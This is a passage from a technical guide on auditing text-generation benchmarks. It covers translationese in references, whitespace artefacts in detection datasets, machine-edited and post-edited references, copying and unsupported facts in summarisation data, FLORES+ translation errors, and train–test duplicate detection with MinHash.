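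Comparing writers can't reveal a habit they all share. If the instructions led everyone to begin with "This article discusses", the phrase would be equally common in every writer's summaries, and only a comparison with ordinary summaries would expose it.

### References that sound translated

Translators share the habit of writing translationese, so a system that translates phrase by phrase will match their references more often than one that rephrases freely.

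Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020), in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, tested this on English-to-German news from the 2019 WMT competition. They asked linguists to rewrite the German references without changing the meaning. A first trial on 100 sentences produced only minor changes, so they told the linguists to paraphrase "as much as possible", changing the sentence structure and using as many synonyms as they could find.

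With the paraphrased references, BLEU scores fell from the forties to about 15, but their rank correlation (Kendall's τ) with human ratings rose from 0.72 to 0.79 across 22 competition entries. Facebook's entry, which people had rated best, came sixth among the top seven with the standard references and first with the paraphrased ones. The paraphrased references gave the better ranking even though raters had found them slightly less accurate than the standard ones, at 81.8 against 85.3 out of 100.

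The matching n-grams help explain why. The 4-gram that Facebook's output shared most often with the standard references was ", sagte er ." (", he said."), with 28 matches. With the paraphrased references, the most frequent 4-grams, including "Wheeling, West Virginia", matched only three times each. German has many ways to report speech, and a system gets credit for ", sagte er ." only if it puts the phrase where the translator did, which is usually where it was in the English. Ignoring common n-grams, as CrystalBLEU does for code, would remove these matches, but the rest of the sentence would still be in English order.

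A second paper, *Human-Paraphrased References Improve Neural Machine Translation* by Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2020), asked what would happen if developers used the paraphrased references while building a system. The researchers built two systems from similar components, choosing the settings of one by its BLEU on standard references and those of the other by its BLEU on paraphrased ones. They then compared the two on a different year's test set:

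| | Tuned on standard references | Tuned on paraphrased references |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU, standard references | 45.0 | 39.8 |
| BLEU, paraphrased references | 13.4 | 13.7 |
| Human rating of quality, out of 6 | 4.27 | 4.72 |
| Preferred for fluency | 27.2% | 63.8% |

The second system scored 5.2 points lower on the usual measure, and most developers would have discarded it, but linguists who rated 1,000 sentences clearly preferred it. It translated "Tomorrow's a different beast" as "Morgen ist alles anders" (tomorrow everything is different), while the first system translated "beast" literally. The n-grams that contributed most to the first system's lead included "Er sagte, dass" ("He said that") and "stellte fest, dass" ("noted that"). Those that counted in the second system's favour had more content, such as "Menschen ums Leben kamen" ("people died").

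The original language of the test sentences also affected scores. The systems were built partly with back-translation, which adds training pairs made by machine-translating German news into English. This lowered standard BLEU from 42.3 to 39.4 on sentences first written in English, but raised it from 35.6 to 43.1 on sentences first written in German, where the reference was natural German. A developer could have concluded that back-translation was harmful or very helpful, depending on which half of the test set they looked at.

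An auditor can therefore start by splitting the references by original language and running the z-test on their n-grams. The results to investigate are phrases such as "Er sagte, dass", rather than names such as "West Virginia", which will come up because of the subject matter. The human ratings make this the clearest evidence that annotation artefacts can reverse a comparison between generation systems, but it covers only one language pair and one kind of text, and differences of a few tenths of a point leave little room for error. *REBEAL* (2026), a study of bias from references, notes that neither improving the references nor removing them has consistently outperformed ordinary reference-based evaluation.

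### Whitespace in detection benchmarks

Benchmarks for detecting machine-written text contain two groups of texts, human and machine. They test detectors, so an artefact in one of these benchmarks can make detectors look better than they are, but it is not evidence of how well any model writes.

In *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026) audited ten sets of scientific texts from six such resources. They trained a simple classifier on 27 features that don't depend on which words a text contains, such as sentence length and the rates of punctuation, digits and line breaks. The classifier's macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the human and machine classes, was between 0.833 and 0.997.

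On abstracts from the SemEval-2024 competition, the classifier scored 0.997, while the winner of the English-only track had an accuracy of 0.975. On abstracts from a 2025 competition, it scored 0.951, against the winner's 0.831. These comparisons are loose because the winners' scores cover whole tracks and the classifier was tested on subsets. Still, a classifier that doesn't understand the text should not come close to the winners' scores.

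Most of the clues in the abstracts came from whitespace. The human abstracts kept the line breaks of their source files, with a median line length of 76 characters, while the machine abstracts came straight from a model as one block. In the SemEval data, every human abstract contained a double space and only 2% of the machine ones did, so a search for two spaces in a row was right 99% of the time. After Voznyuk and Grabovoy standardised the formatting, the classifier's score fell from 0.997 to 0.729.

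Whether a detector can exploit this depends on its tokeniser. RoBERTa, a language model whose tokeniser keeps whitespace, scored 0.997 on the SemEval abstracts after training. DeBERTa, whose tokeniser discards line breaks and repeated spaces, scored 0.711. RoBERTa lost this advantage on four benchmarks without the formatting difference, where it put every text in the same class. Training it on standardised text raised its average score on these benchmarks from 0.333 to 0.652.

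Detectors trained on other data can rely on formatting too. The researchers gave machine-written abstracts the line breaks, spacing, quotation marks and dashes typical of the human ones, without changing a word. This reversed 42% to 58% of one public detector's correct decisions, beyond the effect of a control edit that imposed typical machine formatting. The detector had detected fewer than half of the machine abstracts before the edits, so these percentages apply to a minority of the texts.

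Some sets stayed easy after the formatting was removed. In two of the collections, human and machine abstracts were formatted alike, but a classifier given the words could still separate them almost perfectly. Voznyuk and Grabovoy treat this as a real difference in style, which a detector may legitimately use.

The 27-feature classifier is easy to reuse on a generation benchmark to predict which batch or website a reference came from. High accuracy would show that the references went through different processing steps, but the BLEU scores could still be right, since scoring tools usually discard extra whitespace before counting n-grams.

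### References that a language model wrote or edited

Human references increasingly contain some machine wording. Writers use language models to draft and polish, and some benchmarks deliberately start from machine output, as WMT planned for its 2026 metrics task. The familiar sign is vocabulary that language models favour. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs*, found that two such words, "crucial" and "additionally", had become more common in Wikipedia articles.

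To turn such increases into an estimate, they had GPT-4o-mini revise a set of articles and measured how much the frequency of each word changed. For a single word, their formula reduces to

$$\eta = \frac{f_{\text{observed}} - f_{\text{expected}}}{f_{\text{expected}} \times r}$$

where η is the estimated share of text that a model has affected and r is the relative change when the model revises a text. If a word used to occur 100 times per million, revision raises that by 80%, and it now occurs 102 times, then η is 2/80, or 2.5%. Using many words and subtracting the trend from before 2023, Huang and colleagues arrived at about 1% for some categories of article. The result varied with the words and texts they chose. Scientific writing seems to have changed much more: Voznyuk and Grabovoy cite an estimate by Kobak and colleagues that 13.5% of biomedical papers from 2024 had help from a language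 model.

These methods work for collections but are nearly useless for single texts. In the example, revised text accounts for only 4.5 of the 102 occurrences per million, so an auditor who deleted every reference containing the word would be wrong about 96% of the time. The list of telltale words also depends on the model, the prompt and the language. A record of how each reference was made is far better evidence of its origin than the words it contains.

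Huang and colleagues also tried to measure the effect on scores. They took FLORES, a translation benchmark based on Wikipedia sentences, kept the English and replaced the other languages with translations by GPT-4o-mini. Most scores went up. For French, Facebook's NLLB system rose from 87.04 to 96.75 BLEU and overtook a Helsinki-NLP system, which rose from 88.39 to 89.40.

One would expect this reversal if NLLB's wording is closer to GPT-4o-mini's. But BLEU scores near 90 are implausibly high for translation, where the strong WMT systems scored about 45, so the size of the effect is doubtful. The explanation also applies only to translation into French. In the other direction, the machine-written French would be the source text, and the scores might have risen because that French was easier to translate.

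References made by post-editing, in which a person corrects a machine translation, can keep the machine's wording. *StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2026) used corrections that Amazon's translators had made to the output of older systems. The corrected texts kept much of the older systems' vocabulary and sentence structure, and were generally worse than what a newer model produced unaided. The researchers decided against BLEU because it would mark down a better, more conversational Hindi translation for departing from the old wording. They used a judge model instead, and professional translators confirmed its main result. Their training method raised the share of Hindi segments that passed every quality check by 14.9 percentage points according to the judge, and by 13.8 according to the translators.

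Benchmarks still use post-edited translations as ordinary references. *Hindsight Quality Prediction Experiments in Multi-Candidate Human-Post-Edited Machine Translation* (2026) scores nine machine translations against a single post-edited text. A system has an advantage if the post-editor started from its output.

Dropping the references may not remove the preference. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes a judge model that scores translations without references. Across the language pairs in the competition, the judge gave post-edited human translations an average rank of 1.3 and human translations written from scratch an average of 13.3. Post-editing may produce more polished text. The judge may also penalise translations less for staying close to the source, as machine output tends to do. There were no human ratings to show whether the post-edited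 translations were better.

Models can also affect a benchmark through its source texts. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 write test sentences in languages such as Bemba and Aymara, then translate one another's sentences into English. An independent metric scored the translations without references. On average, each model ranked 0.09 to 0.24 places higher among the three on its own sentences than on the others'. A simple n-gram count revealed part of the problem, as 22.3% of Gemini's texts and 5.8% of GPT-4.1's contained at least ten repeated 4-grams, while none of Claude's did. When the models wrote a reference along with each source, all three produced sentences that were easier for them to translate.

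Machine-written references can still be useful. *BLEUBERI* (2025) found that when language models wrote the references, BLEU agreed surprisingly well with human preferences between answers to general instructions. Agreement improved with more references, especially from stronger models. Using several models probably helps because no single model's wording decides the score. These results are for a different task from translation.

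An auditor can check whether post-edited references favour one system by comparing the gaps between systems' scores on those references with the gaps on references that people wrote from scratch for the same sources. If one system is far ahead only on the post-edited references, and its long n-grams match them unusually often, that system or a closely related one probably produced the drafts that were edited.

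## Comparing sources with references: copied and unsupported content

An auditor should count tokens and n-grams in the sources alone before comparing them with the references. If most test items involve much the same task, the average score mainly reflects how well a system does that task, however good the references are.

### Skewed inputs

The WebNLG benchmark asks systems to turn database facts into sentences. Each fact consists of two entities and a predicate, the relation between them. For example, the predicate "founder" links SAGE Publications to Sara Miller McCune, and one participant turned this into "Sara Miller McCune founded SAGE Publications." *Evaluation rules!* (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and colleagues, 2020) reports that "country" occurs 2,150 times in the training set, while 76 of the 246 predicates occur fewer than ten times each.

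Van Miltenburg and colleagues also counted the ways people expressed each predicate, using an enriched version of the dataset that replaces names with slots. Among the single-fact items, 177 texts about "location" used only 22 different templates, but 16 texts about "order" used 15. They divide the number of templates by the number of texts, and expect predicates with a low ratio to be easier for a system. The ratio is not very informative when there are few texts. For example, "FullName" has the highest possible value, 1.00, but only three texts.

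They predicted that systems would do worse on rare predicates, but did not test this. If they are right, a skewed test set can hide large differences between systems, as in this invented example:

| | Common predicates (90% of items) | Rare predicates (10%) | Average over items | Average of the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 60 | 20 | 56.0 | 40.0 |
| System B | 57 | 40 | 55.3 | 48.5 |

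System A ranks first on the usual average, although System B is twice as good on the rare predicates and only slightly worse on the common ones. Van Miltenburg and colleagues recommend scoring subsets of the data separately. To test whether rarity itself causes the low scores, they also propose generating artificial datasets with rules and varying how often each predicate occurs, since the rare predicates in a crowdsourced dataset may also be harder for other reasons.

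### Novel n-grams, coverage and density

The simplest comparison between a source and its reference is the share of novel n-grams:

$$\text{novelty}_n = \frac{\text{number of n-grams in the reference that do not occur in its source}}{\text{number of n-grams in the reference}}$$

Take this lowercased pair:

- Source: the city council voted on tuesday to close the old swimming pool because repairs would cost too much
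- Reference: council voted on tuesday to close ageing swimming pool permanently

Two of the reference's ten tokens, "ageing" and "permanently", are not in the source, so 20% of its unigrams are novel. Three of its 9 bigrams (33%), 4 of its 8 trigrams (50%) and 4 of its 7 4-grams (57%) are also novel. Novelty normally rises with n, just as n-gram precision falls, so in a dataset with 80% novel 4-grams, most of the words in the references may still come from the sources.

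Grusky, Naaman and Artzi (2018), in *Newsroom*, proposed two measures that use copied runs of any length. Their program starts at the first token of the reference and looks for the longest run from there that also occurs in the source. It records this run as a fragment, jumps to the token after it and repeats the search. If a token doesn't occur in the source at all, the program skips it. With F for the fragments, |f| for the length of a fragment and |S| for the length of the reference, the measures are:

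$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{f \in F} |f|, \qquad \text{density} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{f \in F} |f|^2$$

The reference above contains a six-token fragment ("council voted on tuesday to close") and a two-token fragment ("swimming pool"). Its coverage is (6 + 2)/10 = 0.8, and its density is (6² + 2²)/10 = 4.0.

Coverage adds no information to the share of novel unigrams. A single matching token counts as a fragment, so coverage is always one minus that share. Density is more informative because it depends on how the copied tokens are arranged. If eight of a reference's ten tokens are copied, coverage is 0.8 in any arrangement, but density is 0.8 if each token is a separate fragment and 6.4 if all eight form a single run.

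Density also depends on length. A reference copied whole has a density equal to its number of tokens, so a 60-token copy scores 60 and a 20-token copy scores 20. A few long copies can dominate a dataset's average, so it is safer to look at the whole distribution. Grusky and colleagues did this for each of the 38 publishers in their dataset and found that every publisher had its own pattern. BuzzFeed's summaries, for instance, rarely contained long copied fragments.

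### What copying the source scores

Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018), in *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!*, compared novelty in four news datasets with the scores of two methods that only copy. One takes the opening of the article, and the other looks at the reference and picks the sentences that match it best. The last two columns are ROUGE-1:

| Dataset | Novel unigrams | Novel bigrams | Novel 4-grams | Opening | Best-matching sentences |
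|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 16.8% | 54.3% | 80.4% | 29.15 | 50.38 |
| Daily Mail | 17.0% | 53.8% | 80.3% | 40.68 | 55.12 |
| New York Times | 22.6% | 55.6% | 80.2% | 31.85 | 52.08 |
| XSum | 35.8% | 83.5% | 98.5% | 16.30 | 29.79 |

XSum, a dataset of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, has by far the most novel wording and rewards copying the least. But CNN and the Daily Mail have almost identical novelty, and copying the opening scores 11.5 points more on the Daily Mail. Part of this gap may arise because the copied opening was three sentences for CNN and four for the Daily Mail. The rest probably reflects where in the article the summaries' content comes from, which none of the novelty figures measure. An auditor can check this by recording where in the source each copied fragment starts.

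Grusky and colleagues split their own data by density into extractive summaries, which copy heavily, abstractive ones, which mostly use new wording, and a mixed group. They then compared the first three sentences of each article, a baseline usually called Lead-3, with their best trained system on ROUGE-1:

| | Extractive | Mixed | Abstractive | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First three sentences | 53.05 | 25.15 | 13.69 | 30.72 |
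| Best trained system | 39.11 | 25.48 | 14.66 | 26.27 |

The baseline scores more than four points higher overall, but only because of the extractive group. In the other two groups, the trained system scores slightly higher on ROUGE-1 but lower on ROUGE-2. The extractive references are easy to match partly because many news sites create their summaries by copying the article's first sentence or paragraph. Grusky and colleagues had removed the summaries that overlapped most with their articles, but many close copies evidently remained.

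A summary can overlap heavily with its article and still be good. When people rated 60 summaries per system, no trained system beat the article's first three sentences. Joining all the fragments shared by the article and reference gave the highest ROUGE scores, but raters scored the results below those of most systems. Whole copied sentences are at least readable, and journalists put the main news first.

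For *Neural Text Summarization* (Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues, 2019), annotators marked the most important sentences in 100 CNN and Daily Mail articles. Nearly 60% of these were in the first third of an article, about 25% in the second and 15% in the last. A good news summariser should therefore favour the opening, but the benchmark can't distinguish a system that recognises important sentences from one that has learned to take the first few. Tests on books or legal documents, which don't have this layout, would show the difference.

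Kryściński and colleagues then examined 13 summarisation systems from 2017 and 2018 on the combined CNN/Daily Mail test set. The systems scored between 39.53 and 41.59 on ROUGE-1, and five of them scored below Lead-3, which involves no learning and scored 40.24. The researchers also compared the systems' outputs with the three opening sentences, and every system matched these far better than it matched the references. Even the system that matched them least, which was meant to rephrase the article, had a ROUGE-4 of 29.6 with the opening and 7.0 with the references.

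Grusky and colleagues report a score of 38.64 for Lead-3 on CNN/Daily Mail, 1.6 points below Kryściński and colleagues' figure. That gap is larger than the 1.35 points by which the best of the 13 systems beat the baseline, so developers need to score a system and its baseline with the same settings.

Rewriting the references can reduce the reward for copying. The references in CLTS, a Chinese news dataset, were taken directly from the articles, and *CNewSum* (2021) found that CLTS had the highest coverage and density of the Chinese datasets compared. After *CLTS+* (2022) reworded the references, the score for using an article's first three sentences as the summary dropped significantly.

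According to *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025), when language models summarise several news articles, their summaries are still closest in meaning to the article they read first. If a benchmark always lists the most important article first, a model with this bias would appear to be selecting the most important content. Shuffling the articles would expose the bias.

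### Web page remnants in news references

Some novel n-grams in news references come from the web page rather than the writer. Kryściński and colleagues found summaries containing links to other stories, placeholder text and unprocessed HTML code. One CNN/Daily Mail reference about the footballer Michael Carrick ends with "READ : Carrick and Man United team-mates enjoy second Christmas party." They used simple search patterns to estimate how many references had such flaws:

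| Dataset | Training set | Validation set | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail | 0.47% | 5.92% | 4.19% |
| Newsroom | 3.21% | 3.22% | 3.17% |

Newsroom's rates are nearly equal because its makers assigned articles to the sets by a calculation on their web addresses, which is effectively random. CNN/Daily Mail's test set has about nine times the training set's rate, so its sets must differ in some other way, such as the date or the processing of the articles. Its flaws probably lower scores slightly, because they are too rare in the training set for a system to have much chance to learn them. The commit bot's messages raised scores because they were equally common in training and testing.

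An auditor can find these remnants by counting how many references contain a phrase and how many of the corresponding sources also contain it. A phrase that appears in many references but is missing from nearly all of their sources is unlikely to summarize anything. "READ :" fits this description, while an ordinary phrase such as "police said" would usually appear in the articles too.

### Facts that the source does not contain

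In the swimming pool example, "ageing" and "permanently" count equally as novel. "Ageing" is a paraphrase of "old", but nothing in the source indicates that the pool will stay closed, so a system could match "permanently" only by guessing.

Unsupported claims are common in XSum's reference summaries. Each summary is the introductory sentence of a BBC article, and the rest of the article is the source. Journalists tend not to repeat everything in the introduction, so a person's first name or the year of an event may appear in the summary but not in the source.

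Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, had three trained annotators compare 500 XSum articles with their references and with the output of four systems. The annotators marked every span that the article did not support. An extrinsic error adds information that is not in the article, and an intrinsic one misrepresents information that is. The table gives the percentage of summaries with at least one word that all three annotators marked:

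| Summary | Extrinsic | Intrinsic | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBC reference | 73.1 | 7.4 | 76.9 |
| BERTS2S, the best system | 64.1 | 16.9 | 73.1 |
| Three other systems | 63.3 to 71.5 | 17.7 to 19.9 | 75.3 to 79.3 |

More than three quarters of the references contained something unsupported, even though a word counted only if all three annotators agreed on it. The best system did better than the references on this measure. An unsupported reference can still be true. One article about the London mayoral election never gives the year, and its reference correctly has "2016". The researchers assumed that the references were true and did not check them, so the 73.1% measures a mismatch between source and reference, not errors by journalists.

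Maynez and colleagues let annotators check the systems' additions against Wikipedia and Google. Of the BERTS2S summaries, 73.1% contained unsupported content, and the annotators agreed that the summary was true anyway in only 7.8% of cases. The references contain names and dates that aren't in the source, so a system trained on them learns to add some of its own. The references can't be the only cause, since the systems also misused information from the article more than twice as often as the journalists did.

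ROUGE correlated only weakly with the annotators' judgement of faithfulness, with a rank correlation of at most 0.20, and BERTScore did no better at 0.19. A classifier that estimated whether the summary followed from the article reached 0.43. When Maynez and colleagues used this classifier to choose among the four systems' summaries for each article, the share of faithful summaries rose from 26.9% for BERTS2S alone to 31.5%, while ROUGE-1 fell from 38.42 to 35.93. Some of that drop was inevitable because the other three systems had much lower ROUGE scores, but anyone who selected systems by ROUGE would still have rejected the more faithful output.

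The classifier also has weaknesses. It was trained on MultiNLI, where the second sentence alone is often enough to predict the label. It marked 20% of the BBC references as contradicting their articles, which is hard to believe because people found misused information in only 7.4% of them. Maynez and colleagues also note that a system could game the classifier by copying one sentence from the article, since a copied sentence always follows from its source.

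N-gram counts can at least help an auditor find the most likely problems. *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection* (2021) analysed the annotations of the 500 references and found that a large share of the added content was names and quantities. These are easy to list automatically, and a novel name or number is much more suspicious than a novel adjective. A person must still check the list, because the source may have "a dozen" where the reference has "12".

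Counting can also miss errors that use only words from the source. If an article reports that Leeds beat Hull and the reference has "Hull beat Leeds", every token is in the source, so coverage is 1.0 and no unigram is novel, but the reference is wrong. Longer n-grams would show only that the word order has changed, as it does in many good paraphrases.

*FEQA* (2020) reports that people agreed less about the faithfulness of XSum summaries than about that of the near-copies produced by systems trained on CNN/Daily Mail. Human judgments of whether a source supports a statement are therefore least reliable when the summary copies least from the source, so several annotators should check each item.

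Researchers should also record separately whether a statement follows from the source and whether it is true. *Hallucinated but Factual!* (2021) labelled the names and other entities in 800 machine-written XSum summaries in this way. *CNewSum* labels the reference summaries in its test set by whether the article contains the necessary information and whether a reader could infer the summary. It keeps the problematic items so that researchers can score systems on each group.

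Whether references are better than current systems' output depends on the dataset. In *Summarization is (Almost) Dead* (2023), human references contained at least as many unsupported statements as GPT-4's summaries, and notably more for multi-article news and code. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (2023) hired freelance writers to summarise 50 articles from CNN/Daily Mail and 50 from XSum, and raters found their summaries much better than the original references. But *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent language models on five datasets and found the human references more informative and more faithful. People preferred the models' summaries mainly for fluency and coherence. Since "human reference" can mean a web page's introduction or a summary someone spent fifteen minutes writing, an auditor shouldn't assume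 any of these results applies to a new benchmark.

### Names and faulty translations in FLORES+

A reference translation should convey everything in the source and add nothing, so omissions and unsupported additions are errors. Copying source text is usually wrong too, except for names, which languages that share an alphabet often spell the same way. Taguchi, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Languages Still Left Behind*, examined both issues in FLORES+, the current version of the FLORES benchmark. FLORES+ contains English sentences from news, travel and children's educational sites, with professional translations into more than 200 languages, and its makers claim translation quality above 90%.

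For each of four languages, a native speaker checked the first 50 translations of the development set. The quality score gives 3 points for a correct sentence, 2 for one with minor errors, 1 for major errors and none for critical ones, as a percentage of the maximum:

| Language | Correct sentences | Sentences with critical errors | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 34 of 50 | 4 | 76% |
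| Asante Twi | 27 of 50 | 0 | 70% |
| South Azerbaijani | 12 of 50 | 1 | 64% |
| Jinghpaw | 1 of 50 | 13 | 40% |

The percentages aren't directly comparable with the claimed 90%, because the FLORES formula is unpublished and Taguchi and colleagues had to devise one. A second formula, which divides weighted errors by the number of words, gave Asante Twi 94% and the other three languages between 71% and 86%. Each language also had only one annotator, so agreement can't be measured. But neither problem could plausibly explain a result as bad as Jinghpaw's, where the annotator often found missing information and mistranslations. In one reference, the police tell people to organise the houses that blocked the way, while the English sentence is about protesters and traffic.

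South Azerbaijani spelling uses a zero-width character to keep certain letters apart within a word, but the references often had a space or nothing in its place. The annotator's corrections changed 16% of the characters, but the word-level edit rate was 64%. A system that spells these words as the annotator prefers would lose many n-gram matches against the uncorrected references, although a reader might barely see the difference. An auditor can find this fault by comparing how often the character appears in the references and in other South Azerbaijani texts.

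Some of the problems came from the English sources. The Jinghpaw annotator knew of no accepted term for "pit stop" or for a "net point" in tennis, and no native word for "spring", since the region where people speak Jinghpaw doesn't have four seasons. The annotators also disagreed with how the translators had handled many names.

Because the sentences contain so many names, Taguchi and colleagues tested what BLEU score copying only the names would get. They used GPT-4o to extract the names from each English sentence and treated those names as the translation, adding the word "dummy" 50 times to avoid the brevity penalty. They scored these outputs against the references in languages with a Latin-based alphabet. The scores were above zero for every language and averaged 0.29.

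They call these scores non-trivial, but 0.29 is on a scale of 0 to 100. A calculation for one sentence shows why it can't be a share of 1. If two separate one-word names match the reference, the output has 52 tokens and a unigram precision of 2/52, or 3.8%. No longer n-gram matches, so the scoring tool replaces the three zeros with small values, here 0.98%, 0.50% and 0.26%:

$$\text{BLEU} = (3.85 \times 0.98 \times 0.50 \times 0.26)^{1/4} \approx 0.8$$

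The average across sentences is even lower because many have no matching name. Taguchi and colleagues argue that such output should ideally score zero, but a correct translation must include the names, so a little credit is not a fault in itself.

The test doesn't show how much names contribute to real systems' scores, because the 50 filler words dilute every match. A better test would replace the names in a system's actual translations with a placeholder, as Caglayan and colleagues did with "a" in captions, and measure how far BLEU falls.

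Taguchi and colleagues' other experiment is more troubling for the benchmark. They took Facebook's NLLB model and trained it further on Jinghpaw folktales and other narratives, dictionary examples and filtered web text. Then they tested it on FLORES+ and on two test sets of their own, one of narratives and one of dialogues. These are the BLEU scores for the larger of two model sizes:

| Direction | Model | Narratives | Dialogues | FLORES+ |
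|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jinghpaw to English | Original | 2.29 | 16.66 | 13.95 |
| Jinghpaw to English | Trained further | 13.40 | 22.44 | 4.87 |
| English to Jinghpaw | Original | 4.15 | 16.95 | 10.97 |
| English to Jinghpaw | Trained further | 12.78 | 23.01 | 3.60 |

In both directions, the original model ranks first on FLORES+ and second on the other two test sets. The narratives favour the retrained model because they come from the same collection as most of its new human-made training data. The dialogues are a fairer test because none of them were in the training data, and the retrained model gained about six points on them. The original model scored higher on the dialogues than on FLORES+, although Taguchi and colleagues write that it does badly on both of their test sets.

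Faulty references can't explain the whole reversal, because BLEU also fell by nine points when the model translated into English. In that direction, the reference is the original English sentence and the source is the poor Jinghpaw translation. The model may have had trouble with the garbled input, or training on folktales may have made it worse at translating news. To separate the effects of bad translations and unfamiliar subjects, someone would have to correct the Jinghpaw sentences in FLORES+ and score both models again on the same items. Some models have also been trained on FLORES itself, which is a separate reason to distrust high scores on it.

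## Duplicates shared by training and test sets

A system trained on a test item can answer it from memory. Benchmark makers usually collect all the items, shuffle them and set some aside for testing, so a test item with duplicates in the data is likely to have at least one in the training set. If 80% of the items go into the training set, the chance is 80% for a test item with one copy elsewhere in the data and 99.8% (1 − 0.2⁴) for one with four.

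An auditor can start with exact matches, which are easy to find, then look for shared n-grams and near-duplicates, and finally read the pairs whose similarity is close to the cut-off.

### Exact matches and shared n-grams

After normalising the text, the auditor looks up each test source, each test reference and each source–reference pair in the training set. The three counts should stay separate, because a reference can recur with a different source. Comparing only item identifiers can miss duplicates. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026), a study of models that check formal translations of written problems, found that its benchmark and training data shared no identifiers. Yet 298 of the 950 benchmark rows (31.4%) repeated a training problem word for word, because 34 problem statements had new identifiers.

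Copies like these do not always raise scores much. In that study, the score was 0.961 on all rows and 0.955 on the rows with unseen problems. Voznyuk and Grabovoy had a similar result with one of their detection benchmarks, which stored each human abstract about five times. Keeping all copies of an abstract on the same side of the split changed macro-F1 by only about 0.005. But in both tasks the system judges a text. In a generation benchmark, it has to produce the copied reference itself, so it can gain more from memorising it.

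Searching for shared n-grams can find long passages that recur in texts that aren't identical. *The Constitution Speaks Nheengatu* (Carraro, Zevallos and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for translation between Portuguese and Nheengatu, an Indigenous language of the Amazon. One of its test sets had no exact copies in the training data, but 23 of that set's 371 Nheengatu references shared an 8-gram with a training reference, because two of the benchmark's collections contain different versions of the same traditional stories.

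These 23 items scored 80.5 on chrF++, a metric based on short character sequences and words. The whole set scored 64.5, or 62.1 without them. By a rough calculation, the 23 items are 6% of the set but carried about 13% of the weight in the score. They are probably longer than most, since the average reference has only about seven words, too few to contain an 8-gram.

### Near-duplicates and MinHash

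Longer texts share more n-grams by chance, so the search for near-duplicates takes length into account. The Jaccard index divides the number of different n-grams that two texts share by the number that occur in either of them:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

"The shop opens at nine on Monday" and "the shop opens at nine on Sunday" have five trigrams each. They share four, and six different trigrams occur in total, so J is 4/6, or 0.67.

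Computing J for every pair is practical for a small benchmark but not for millions of documents. MinHash, which Andrei Broder introduced in 1997, replaces each text with a list of numbers that is much quicker to compare. A hash function gives every trigram an effectively random number, and the program keeps only the lowest number in each text. With three hash functions, the values might be:

| Trigram | Occurs in | Hash 1 | Hash 2 | Hash 3 |
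|---|---|---|---|---|
| the shop opens | both | 52 | 17 | 80 |
| shop opens at | both | 31 | 64 | 45 |
| opens at nine | both | 8 | 90 | 29 |
| at nine on | both | 77 | 38 | 61 |
| nine on monday | Monday only | 46 | 5 | 72 |
| nine on sunday | Sunday only | 60 | 71 | 33 |

The lowest numbers are 8, 5 and 29 for the Monday sentence and 8, 17 and 29 for the Sunday sentence. Two of the three pairs match, so the estimate of J is 0.67. This works because each of the six trigrams is equally likely to have the lowest number, and the sentences match whenever that trigram is one of the four they share. The estimate equals J exactly only by chance, since there are so few hash functions, but it gets closer to J as the number of functions grows.

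To avoid comparing every pair of lists, the program divides each list into r bands of b numbers. It then considers only pairs of texts that agree on at least one whole band. For two texts with a Jaccard index of s, the probability of this is

$$P = 1 - (1 - s^{b})^{r}$$

The choice of b and r determines how many near-duplicates the search misses. Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, used 8 bands of 8 numbers to clean a corpus of Polish texts from 1800 to 1918. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, used 450 bands of 20 on four large English corpora. The formula gives these probabilities of finding a pair:

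| Jaccard index | Kocur's settings | Lee and colleagues' settings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 13% | 2% |
| 0.7 | 38% | 30% |
| 0.8 | 77% | 99% |
| 0.9 | 99% | 100% |

Both used a cut-off of 0.8, so Kocur's search would miss almost a quarter of the pairs exactly at the cut-off. The other settings would miss almost none of them but need 9,000 numbers per document instead of 64. Lee and colleagues then computed the actual Jaccard index of each pair they found and, if it was above 0.8, the edit similarity, which is one minus the number of token edits divided by the length of the longer text. For the shop sentences, the edit similarity is 1 − 1/7, or 0.86.

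These settings suit documents better than short references. Both studies used 5-grams, which give the shop sentences a Jaccard index of only 0.5. If the differing word were in the middle, the index would be zero. In a 100-token text, changing one word in the middle lowers the index only to 0.90. For one-sentence references, an auditor should use single words or bigrams, or compute edit similarity directly.

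Lee and colleagues found that between 0.7% and 14.4% of the validation texts in their four corpora had a near-duplicate in the training set. The highest rate was in RealNews, a corpus of news articles whose makers had already removed articles with the same first 100 characters. That check fails when two websites publish the same story with different openings.

The duplicates clearly lowered perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. Transformer-XL, a language model trained on a corpus of news sentences, had a perplexity of 10.1 on validation items with a near-duplicate in the training set and 23.6 on unique ones. Another experiment in the same paper suggests that repeated texts being easier to predict is not the whole explanation. Models trained on the web corpus C4 without its duplicates were significantly worse on the repeated validation items than models trained on the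 full corpus, while the smaller models all performed about equally on the unique items.

### Reading pairs near the cut-off

Any cut-off is partly arbitrary, so an auditor should sort the pairs by similarity and read some from just above and just below it. At an edit similarity of almost exactly 0.8, Lee and colleagues found pairs such as advertisements for parking near two restaurants, with little changed except the name. In a benchmark for writing weather reports from data, two reports might differ only in their temperatures, which are what the model has to get right. An auditor can't decide from similarity alone whether to treat such a pair as duplicates.

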